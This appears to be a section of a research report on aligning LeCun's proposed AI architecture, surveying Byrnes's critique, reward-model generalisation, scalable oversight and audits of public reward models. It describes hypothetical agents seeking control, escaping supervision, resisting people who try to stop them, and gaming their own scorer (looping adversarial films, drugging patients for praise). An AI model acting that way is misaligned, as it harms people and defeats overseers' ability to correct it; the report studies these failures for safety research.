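Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, first considers the drives that have nothing to do with people. His argument uses *instrumental convergence*, the idea that whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, has resources, and prevents others from changing its aims, even if it doesn't value any of these for their own sake.

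A robot that avoids hunger will try to keep its battery charged. If it realizes that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to or, better, to make sure it can recharge without asking. A robot that avoids pain has a similar reason to make sure that nobody can hurt it. A curious robot may foresee that people won't give it enough new things to do, which gives it a reason to escape their supervision.

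Byrnes objects to deleting these three drives because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and because useful aims create the same incentives. For example, an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also does better with more resources and no interruptions. The suggestion to treat the machines well relies on a comparison with people, who feel hunger and pain and can still be excellent colleagues. But most people also care about others and about social norms. Byrnes compares a machine without such motives to a sociopath, who may respond to kindness by cooperating only while it benefits them.

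LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't correlate with a desire to dominate, even among humans, and that people will design the machines' goals. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because the agent he describes seeks control only as a means to other goals. It does require an agent that plans far ahead and understands people well enough to foresee that they might withhold a charger. The planner in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* was tested over sequences of 5 and 10 actions, so the concern applies to the agents LeCun hopes to build, not to today's prototypes. Designers could also reduce the incentive to seek control by capping a drive, so that a full battery has zero cost and a second battery brings no benefit, but the robot would still have a reason to secure the first one.

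### A prosocial score from labelled video

LeCun's list also includes drives that should make the agent kind, but he describes them only in phrases, such as perceiving joy in nearby humans. Byrnes tries to turn these phrases into a procedure, and says that he may have guessed wrong. Engineers record video while the robot flails about at random. They pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions:

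- Am I interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Am I in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising me right now?
- Is a human in pain right now?

The engineers combine the answers in a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain. They train a neural network to predict this score for any frame, freeze the network, and put it into the Intrinsic Cost. In this report's terms, the network is a frozen reward model with five readable criteria.

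Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin. Delirious, they praise it and thank it for keeping the drip on. If we add the first four ratings and subtract the fifth, this scene gets 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39, the highest possible score. A pleasant family dinner might get 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a total of 26.

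This can happen without the network making a mistake, because someone who sees one frame of a smiling patient could honestly give it those ratings. The five questions leave out consent, health and everything that happened before the frame, so the sedated patients are another case of the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. People could find this fault by reading the rubric, which is a point in favour of readable reward functions.

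Byrnes accepts that the robot might not act this way, noting that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although it would presumably feel good. What an agent pursues depends on what it has learned to expect from its plans as well as on what would score highly if it happened.

Commenters on Byrnes's post suggested better scores. One suggestion was to have the agent predict how people today, properly informed and free from manipulation, would judge the future it is about to create. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to improve on LeCun's phrases. But his standard was a strong reason to believe that the finished machine won't want to kill us, and he knew of no proposal that met it.

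### Errors in the fixed scorer

Even if the engineers have found the right questions, the frozen network must still apply them to things it has never seen. It learned from videos of a clumsy robot, and a capable agent will encounter scenes that look nothing like those videos.

The agent also influences which scenes it encounters. In Byrnes's example, it notices that films of happy people lower its cost, because the frozen network can't tell a film from a room full of people. It starts making its own films, finds while adjusting the settings in its editing software that certain textures lower the cost much further, and plays the result on a loop. Attackers usually construct such inputs, called *adversarial examples*, to fool somebody else's network, but here the agent finds them for a network inside itself by looking for low cost. If people then try to stop the film, the agent has a reason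 to resist them.

LeCun made the cost module immutable to prevent drift, but this also means the agent can't correct any mistake in it that the checkers missed. The engineers could correct the module in the next version if they notice the mistake and still control the machine.

### Errors in the learned critic

Even if the fixed scorer gave the right cost to every state that occurs, the agent would still have to choose among plans it hasn't carried out. It relies on the critic for this, which learned from past states and the costs that followed them. A new kind of plan may have no close precedent in the agent's memory, and an agent that can invent new technology will have many such plans to consider.

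Suppose there are 1,000 familiar plans with a true cost of 50 each and 1,000 novel plans with a true cost of 60 each. The critic's estimates are right on average for both groups, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 5 for novel ones. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean.

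| Plans | True cost | Typical size of the critic's error | Lowest predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 50 | 1 | about 46.8 |
| 1,000 novel | 60 | 5 | about 43.8 |

The agent will probably choose a novel plan, although every novel plan is worse than every familiar one. It expects a cost of about 44, but the actual cost is 60. Searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost has steered it towards the plans whose costs the critic estimates least reliably. Byrnes describes this as brainstorming that seeks out the critic's anomalies, and adds that such a plan would look to the agent like a clever, unconventional solution.

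Checking the fixed scorer would have revealed nothing, because it assigns the correct cost of 60 once the agent has carried out the plan. The agent can then train the critic on that result, so the critic's errors can be corrected in a way that the fixed scorer's can't. Like online feedback, this training helps only with mistakes that the agent can make once without unacceptable harm.

An agent without a critic could predict every consequence with the world model and have the Intrinsic Cost score the predicted states directly, as LeCun's guardrails do. The critic exists because this is slow. Without it, the agent must either ignore everything beyond the last predicted state or predict further and further ahead. The search would then favour plans whose consequences the world model wrongly predicts to be harmless. In 2024 LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems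 still to solve, specifically how to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain. His slides also mention planning for the worst case, which would help when the world model's range of predictions includes the bad outcome.

Byrnes considered penalising plans for being unfamiliar. He thinks the idea has some promise, but the most obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research. Pessimistic reward models have the same drawback.

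### A fixed module with changing inputs

A commenter pointed out that the Intrinsic Cost in LeCun's paper receives the state of the world as the perception module or the world model represents it, not video frames. Byrnes granted that this might make the scorer's errors less severe, but said it makes labelling harder, because people would have to rate lists of numbers they can't read. He also asked how an immutable module is supposed to work when its inputs change with learning.

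Suppose the perception module produces two numbers, the first for human pain and the second for noise, and the Intrinsic Cost is ten times the first. After more training, the first number represents noise and the second represents pain. The world model has learned the new order and predicts just as well as before. The Intrinsic Cost still multiplies the first number by ten, so the agent now avoids noise and ignores pain. Comparing the Intrinsic Cost with its certified version would not reveal the problem, because the two are identical.

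Real representations would probably drift gradually, but nothing in their usual training holds them in place. The slides by LeCun from April 2026 describe LeWorldModel, which learns by predicting the next state while spreading all states into a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. If we rotate the cloud, and the world model's predictions with it, the predictions are as accurate as before and the cloud has the same shape. For a linear cost w·z, where z is the state and R is the rotation,

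w·z = (Rw)·(Rz).

To keep the same meaning, the weights w would have to rotate together with the state, which an immutable module can't allow.

Planners that aim at a goal picture avoid this problem because the current encoder processes both the picture and the scene, so a rotation leaves the distance between them unchanged. But that distance reflects only what the encoder keeps. For scenes where little of the picture moves, *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* adds a training objective that requires the network to infer the agent's action from two successive states. These planners also can't be given a goal such as "no one is suffering", because nobody can supply a picture of it.

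Engineers could freeze perception and the world model along with the cost module, but then the agent couldn't form new concepts. Or they could connect the cost module directly to sensors, whose readings keep their physical meaning. That works for battery charge or force on a joint, but no sensor measures human welfare.

### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, replied that a modified version of LeCun's architecture might be alignable. In the discussion under the post, he describes immutability as a matter of degree. In his view, an "immutable" module still learns, but very slowly, as engineers revise it between versions. Engineers can also slow the world model's learning so that the critic, the tools for interpreting the system and people's own understanding keep up with it. Additional networks could translate the agent's internal states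 into text. He suggests that the world model's higher levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time to let people adjust.

This would deal with changing inputs and give checkers something stable to examine. But it would also give up much of what LeCun wants, since he lists quick adaptation among the aims for AMI Labs' systems. A competitor that let its world model learn freely would have a large advantage.

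Leventov also proposes an "altruism controller", a module that records how much the prosocial and the self-interested drives usually contribute to plans in each kind of situation. For example, battery use might matter most when the agent plans an arm movement, and human happiness when it plans a day. If self-interest contributes unusually much to a plan, the controller makes the agent reconsider it. This makes good use of separate, readable cost terms, but it wouldn't catch the robot with the heroin drips, because that plan's appeal comes from the prosocial terms.

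To address the critic's errors, Leventov suggests further components that judge whether a plan respects ethics, science and sound reasoning as people understand them. He acknowledges that people disagree about these, that the controller could fail, and that the approach would require an enormous amount of new science. Byrnes replies that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions counted.

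### Byrnes's search for a reward function

Byrnes works full-time on what that code should be. He is somewhat encouraged that most people care about others, because some mechanism in the brain must produce the drives behind that. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent of the Intrinsic Cost for the whole human brain, but he guesses that it would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that only a fraction of it matters for AI.

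If he is right, a reward function short enough to read could produce human kindness. A thousand lines of 40 characters hold at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 2.3 million bits in the illustration of Marklund and colleagues' bound. But that bound treats outcomes as independent, whereas a brain can apply a few simple drives to concepts it has learned from experience. Byrnes allows that a kind adult might also need a human body and a childhood among people. The same drives also produce very different adults, so a checker couldn't tell from reading the code what a particular agent will come to want.

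Byrnes has continued to make this argument. In April 2025 he criticised *The Era of Experience*, an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, under almost the same title as his critique of LeCun. In December 2025 he called for a field of "reward function design".

Byrnes also mentions an approach that doesn't require a perfect reward function. If researchers could read the trained critic well enough, they could check directly what the agent finds attractive, whatever the fixed module contains. Having a separate critic helps because researchers know where it is stored, what it does and how it is updated, even if it consists of a trillion unreadable numbers. But they would then have to check a large part of the agent that keeps changing, rather than a small, fixed part.

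### Which objections apply beyond this design

Byrnes's points about hunger and pain, and about the five questions, apply to LeCun's sketch, and a more careful designer could avoid these problems. The same is true of the adjustable weights and the policy that acts without consulting the cost. The incentive to seek control is a more general problem that comes with almost any open-ended goal, and a fixed reward module doesn't cause it.

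Any fixed function that has to recognise something like human welfare in sensory or learned inputs is prone to the scorer's errors. A proof checker avoids them because its inputs are strings of symbols and its rules cover every string. It also handles changing inputs, unlike a linear head on a network that is still training.

Critic errors can affect any agent that chooses plans by a learned estimate of future reward, however good the reward function is. The damage depends on when the true score arrives. An agent that searches for proofs may waste a week on a hopeless approach that its critic rated highly, but the checker rejects the result before anyone relies on it. A robot that reorganises a hospital learns its plan's true score from what happens to the patients. Guardrails are supposed to score the plan in advance, but they have to rely on the world model's prediction of what will happen.

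## The argument that judging outcomes is easier than producing them

Byrnes thinks nobody knows what code to write for a safe AI's reward function. Perhaps nobody has to write it. In 2024 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued that machines learn to judge outcomes more easily than they learn to bring them about, so a learned reward model should hold up in new situations at least as well as the agent's abilities do. He was answering a common argument for expecting disaster, which says that an AI's abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations while its good behaviour breaks down. He gives five reasons:

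1. Reward models are small and easy to train. Developers often add one simple layer to a language model, give it little attention, and find that it works. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do.
2. A judge can play safe. If it is unsure whether something is good, it can assume the thing is bad. An agent that has to act and learn can't avoid everything unfamiliar.
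3. Checking is often easier than finding, as with mathematical proofs.
4. Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or from being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Far more people criticise outcomes than achieve them.
5. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, years before they can get it for themselves.

These arguments assume that human values are fairly simple to compute, and that a language model learns them with almost no additional training because people write about them constantly.

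Millidge also concedes that an unrestrained policy with much greater representational power could find a reward model's weaknesses. Training a far more capable agent on a small reward model deliberately creates that gap, so the plan could still be unsafe even if all five reasons are right.

### How small a reward model is

The usual small layer is the linear head, which reads the hidden state h of a large network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* works out what such a head learns from one comparison when the large network stays fixed. If the preferred answer has hidden state h⁺ and the rejected one has h⁻, training changes the score of any other answer, with hidden state h, in proportion to

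h·(h⁺ − h⁻).

Training a reward model with a linear head raises its score for a new answer if the network represents that answer as more like the preferred answer than the rejected one, regardless of wording. In one experiment, researchers wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. Models with a linear head then ranked reworded answers perfectly. Implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more probable training has made it, ranked about 2 per cent of them correctly.

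The reward head generalises because the network beneath it has already sorted answers by meaning. In Skywork-Reward, the head has about one in two million of the model's parameters. Its success suggests that judging is easy for a system that has already learned language, but people would have to verify that whole system as well as the head.

Reward models that are small from top to bottom are better evidence for Millidge. Pan tested some on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs, with these accuracies in per cent:

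| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One generalist, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The comparison favors the small models, as Pan acknowledges, because they saw both answers at once, while the official test has the reward model score each answer separately. Each specialist also handled only one subject, whereas a reward model for a very capable agent would have to handle many. A single small model that handled all three subjects scored 15 points below the large one and lower than even the specialists with 150 million parameters. Pan tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights but couldn't get a model that did well in every subject.

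### Tests in unfamiliar situations

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how far a reward model's judgement carries over to kinds of instructions it wasn't trained on. They trained LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model with 30 billion parameters, to say which of two answers follows an instruction better, and tested it using 69 pairings of training and test data.

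Some of the results seem to support Millidge. A model trained on Python programming problems was right 84 per cent of the time about American history, and one trained on easy pattern puzzles was right 75 per cent of the time about much harder ones. But other tests separated following instructions from features that usually accompany it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, although capitals would earn the writer $100. The reward models often preferred the disobedient answer in tests like this.

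Accuracy averaged 66 per cent over all 69 pairings, where guessing gets 50. The reward model's choices matched those of a crude rule more often, 70 per cent of the time. That rule picks whichever answer is more probable under the original language model. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward model hadn't learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. It favoured answers that resemble internet text, and seems to have relied on other features that correlated with following instructions in its training data.

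After training on a few hundred examples of the target kind, the same network got nearly everything right in most of the tests. The failures therefore happened because ordinary reward training hadn't made the score depend on information the network already had. This is a problem for the idea that values take almost no extra work to learn, because a reward model's score has to depend on what the network has learned about values. Larger models did better in the ordinary tests but, on average, no better in the ones designed to expose a particular mistake. The researchers also tried techniques that read the network's internal representations directly, and the best of these was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 hardest pairings.

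Those results are three years old, and developers now start from much stronger networks. The experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* used six newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | more of the same | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | the same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
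| General chat | maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | more of the same | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | maths from another collection | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The linear head does better than the implicit score on new wording, but it did worse in the shift from chat to maths and code. The reward models that were 97 per cent accurate on maths were no better than chance on chat and code.

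Neither study compares a reward model with the abilities of an agent trained on the same material, so neither refutes the claim that judgement generalises *further* than capability. That claim could be true and still not help much, because training an agent on a reward model requires accurate scores, even if the agent's skills would have failed before the scores did. Clymer and colleagues add that the reward model has to do well in the worst case, because the agent may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

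### Playing safe when unsure

Treating uncertainty as bad is a form of pessimism, so it fails where the reward model is confidently wrong. Clymer and colleagues sorted predictions into five bands of confidence and compared the confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. On the 15 hardest pairings, the typical gap for ordinary fine-tuning was 0.37, equivalent to a model being 90 per cent sure but right 53 per cent of the time. The techniques that read internal representations reduced the gap to about 0.3.

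Random guessing with matching low confidence gave a gap of only 0.01. A reward model like that would report its uncertainty accurately, but an agent that treated every uncertain outcome as bad would have no acceptable action left. Caution therefore requires a reward model that is accurate in enough cases to be useful and reports high uncertainty in the rest. Millidge recommends caution, and it may well be a good policy, but the reward models tested here couldn't have supported it reliably.

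### Checking a proof and checking a plan

Suppose a map shows towns and roads, and someone wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Finding one can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it on the map. Leike and colleagues used this problem in 2018 to illustrate why evaluating might be easier than producing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested the problem on a language model with 1 billion parameters. After being trained as an implicit reward model, it told valid trips from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time on new maps, but it never produced a valid trip when asked for one. The model learned to check trips without learning to find them, which clearly supports Millidge.

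The standard for a valid round trip is fixed. Every step must follow a road and every town must appear once, so a checker with the map needs only the list of towns. Checking the claim that a map has no such trip is hard, because nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every map. Claims about safety often have this form. To confirm that a program has no security hole or that a plan will hurt nobody, a checker has to exclude every possible counterexample, while a critic needs only one to refute the claim.

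"This is good for people" is harder still. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give three reasons why a person may fail to score what an AI has done. The person may see only part of it, may lack the competence to assess it (a proposed proof of a difficult conjecture, say), or may be unable to put a number on their own values. They model the first two like this:

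true score = R₁λ₁ + R₂λ₂ + …

score given = R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + …

Each R is how much the person values some feature of the behaviour, λ is how much of that feature is present, and ε is how much the person believes is present. The simulated robot hand that hovered between the ball and the camera did not grasp the ball, so if a grasped ball is worth 1, the true score is 0. An evaluator whose values are sound but who believes the hand has grasped the ball gives it 1.

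Lang and Forré suggest modelling the evaluator's beliefs as well. If developers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can reward holding the ball and ignore the hovering. Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the evaluator's values exactly when the beliefs are known and varied enough. But the work is theoretical, and they concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about. They also cite experiments in which language models misled people who were short of time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

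"Good for people" still has a meaning, since nearly everyone would agree after a fatal fire that it was bad. But a plan can be harder to judge than a proof, because a proof contains everything needed to check it, while whether a plan is good may depend on events years away. Leike and colleagues give the example of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, an outcome people can't evaluate directly because its effects are delayed.

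Defenders of the argument point out that a manager can check work she couldn't have done, and that a shopper can choose a decent air conditioner without knowing how to build one. They are right, and this is why reward modelling works as well as it does. But the shopper also has an easier task because she can return the machine if it fails, and because the manufacturer hasn't searched through millions of designs for the one she will most overrate.

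### Children, critics and con artists

The comparison with children shows only that having values is easy, while a reward model has to copy someone else's. A child can't easily be wrong about wanting ice cream, because the standard is her own preference, but a reward model can be wrong about another person's preferences in any situation it hasn't seen.

In the comparison with adults, Millidge treats "not knowing what you want" as a separate problem from misjudging outcomes. For a reward model they are the same problem, because a person who doesn't know what they want can't supply correct scores. People also disagree about outcomes they know well, such as whether a president did a good job. Defenders reply that a judgement is mistaken only if it departs from the judge's own values. That definition is reasonable, but developers must then decide whose values count before they can verify anything.

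Human judgement also fails regularly when someone is trying to make it fail. Frauds, slot machines and flattery all depend on people mistaking a bad situation for a good one. The position of a reward model under optimisation seems closer to these cases than to ordinary life.

There is also an argument that judging outcomes is harder than producing them, because errors in judgment are less likely to be corrected. An agent that misremembers the strength of steel will find out when its simulated bridge collapses, and any agent with a goal has a reason to fix that error. A reward model that slightly overvalues flattery gets no such signal, so it stays wrong until a person notices, and the people being flattered may be reluctant to report it.

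### Knowing values and being moved by them

A year before Millidge, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had already gone a long way towards supplying the function that people had thought would be so hard to write. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky had told a story in which a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true when an explosion throws her out. The wish left out her survival, her health and everything else the person cared about.

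Barnett separates the problem of obtaining an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would, from the problem of building an AI that cares about maximising it. He claims progress only on the first. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly well, in answers anyone could read. He expected people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the reply as an adequate human value function.

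According to Barnett's summary, MIRI replies that a powerful AI would know what people want, and that the hard part has always been getting it to care. Soares has written that most of the problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in science generally.

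Barnett answers that all three had treated both problems as hard, and quotes them in support. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room while filling a cauldron, and said the first difficulty was everything Mickey's instructions left out. Barnett reads Bensinger's essay "The genie knows but doesn't care" as a warning about an AI that cares too much about the flawed function its makers gave it.

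Barnett seems to me largely right about the history, but the implications for a separate reward model are less clear. The value function he describes is a whole language model, so people can read its verdicts but not how it reaches them. He also requires it only to match average human judgement, and thinks it unreasonable to ask for more. Other critics object that the standard has to rise with the power of the optimiser, because an agent that searches hard enough will find outcomes that an ordinary person would wrongly approve. MIRI's point about caring also stands, because even if one part of a system contains a perfect value function, it remains to be shown that the agent trained on it has the same goals.

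### Training on tasks without an answer key

Stories and research plans have no answer key, so they are a good test of how much a model can improve using its own judgement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A larger Claude model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans.

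A copy of the model being trained then did the judging, with the same grading instructions as the expert. This recovered 8 per cent of the possible gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans, or about 3 and 7 points, before the expert's scores began to fall. If judging were much easier than producing in these tasks, the model's own verdicts should have improved it more.

The expert's help could make a large difference, depending on its form. When the expert wrote a rubric for the weaker judge, training recovered about 35 per cent of the gain in both tasks, which for plans was no better than using no rubric. Repeatedly retraining the judge on the expert's full written assessments recovered all of the gain, and needed only a third as many expert assessments as direct training for stories and a tenth as many for plans. Judges retrained on the expert's scores without the written reasons were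 much easier to exploit. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants an interpretable reward model, because the readable rubric did worse than retraining on written assessments, which changes the judge's parameters in ways that are hard to interpret.

The expert in these experiments was stronger than the model being trained. Ye and Benton chose this setup to study experts who can judge well but don't have time to judge everything. Their results don't cover experts who are weaker than the model.

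### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed a plan for that case. People first train an agent A₁ on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for instance, people would use assistants that summarise the plot, track the characters and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant for each by ordinary reward modelling.

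The plan also offers a way to approach claims like "this plan will hurt nobody". One agent proposes a plan x, another looks for an objection y, and a person judges only whether x survives y. In the notation of logic, the pair are working on a statement of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning that there is a plan x which passes the test φ against every objection y. The person never has to think of all the objections. They do have to rely on the second agent to find the serious ones, and φ still has to be something a person can judge.

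In recursive reward modelling, people still judge outcomes and agents work out how to reach them. The reward stays separate from the policy, and evaluation has to be easier than production only from one step to the next. But the judge is no longer small, because a person scores A₁₀ with the help of A₉, which is nearly as capable as A₁₀ and just as hard to interpret. The judge may not be independent either, since Leike and colleagues allow the agents to share parameters or even to be copies of one another, and such agents could share blind spots. As the chain grows, the person does a smaller part of the judging and has to take more on trust.

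Every aspect of the result also has to be evaluated. If nobody checks a novel for plagiarism, for example, the agent writing it may plagiarise. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects the first has left out.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. If each of ten steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy agent, the whole chain would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Each step would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent for the chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and agents that look for one another's mistakes might reduce errors. Leike and colleagues say that if someone could prove a limit on the errors, the argument for trusting the last agent would work like a proof by induction.

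### How weaker judges do now

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often such chains would succeed, when each model that passes inspection becomes the trusted inspector of a stronger one. The estimates are based on how models of different ability performed in four oversight games. Those below are for a system 400 Elo points stronger than its first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success |
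|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. The estimates come from games and depend on the model that Engels fitted to them, but even the best rate is about 50%.

Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, also does well in experiments with human and AI judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several experiments that compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. Judges were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. Many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is usually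 in the same weaker position as a judge in consultancy, because no second model argues against the first.

Researchers have begun to ask whether debate also gives better rewards for training, which is what matters for a reward model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer, and concludes that debate helps. It also cites earlier work in which criticism written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the criticism sometimes described problems that didn't exist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions many cases in which feedback from a small, specialised verifier improved a strong language model in some respect.

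*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps the single adviser but limits its influence. The user accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If that maximum is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten of them, however persuasive the adviser is. The judge is again small enough that people could verify it. But somebody has to break the claim into such checks, and it is hard to see how to do that for a claim like "this plan is good for people".

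## What audits of trained reward models have found

Developers can examine the reward model they plan to use before training an agent on it. Researchers who examined reward models with public weights found faults in every one and could repair some of them. Verification must also show that no serious fault remains.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The researchers scored every token on each model's list as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they covered every possible one-token answer to that question. The list has about 128,000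 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including emoji, scraps of computer code and words in many languages.

Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and to words such as "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to broken code, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals", just below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear often in training examples that raters rejected as unsafe, so the reward models learned to give the names themselves low scores.

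Few people would name any group as the greatest thing ever, so a low score is weak evidence on its own. The researchers therefore compared the reward models with users' choices on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which they rank higher. Users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 topics.

| Topic | Rank among website users | Average rank across the ten reward models |
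|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two reward models it averaged 0.55, so they ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the website's users it averaged 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the topics, so this gap doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the reward models. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to justify, since developers train them for the same purpose and nearly all of these had done well on the same benchmark.

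The reward models were also worse at ranking bad things than good ones. Among the 100 topics that users ranked highest, τ was 0.19. Among the 100 lowest, it was 0.08, close to random. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models placed it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues point out that raters usually say which answer is better, not which is worse, and that this may make reward models less sensitive at the bottom of the scale. That would be a problem for any agent whose most important job is to avoid disasters.

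Scoring every possible answer is impractical for answers of even three tokens. The Gemma token list allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ of them, which would take over 500 years to score at a million per second. So the researchers adapted a method that attackers use against chatbots, which starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another to raise the score. On the smaller Gemma model, "LOVE" alone had scored 4.6. The search found that two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4, although nothing in the one-token scores had indicated that stray formatting could double the score.

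### Values inherited from the underlying model

Most reward models are built from ordinary language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the original model's value biases remain after training on preference comparisons. They used 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual goals, such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, such as "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

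The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both. Another pair of reward models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also showed a striking gap. However, their training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to write, which may preserve its leanings too.

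Neither leaning is a mistake. People had supplied exactly the same judgments in both cases, so checking the judgments would not have revealed any difference. This is the identifiability problem again, since the comparisons did not determine the leaning and it depended on the choice of language model. Christian and colleagues add that they tested only one of many possible contrasts, and that more data may be needed to settle several at once. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, the Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

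### Following the score through the network

Scoring answers shows what a reward model favours but not how it gets there. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, addresses this by using the head's weights w as a measuring stick at every depth of the network. If hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, the library computes

rₗ = w·hₗ + b

for the preferred and the rejected answer, and finds the layer at which the difference between them reaches half its final size. Over about 695 pairs per model, this happened around 90 per cent of the way through Skywork-Reward, whether the pair tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM it happened between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through on average, and varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w, and Nadaf used the average of the 19.

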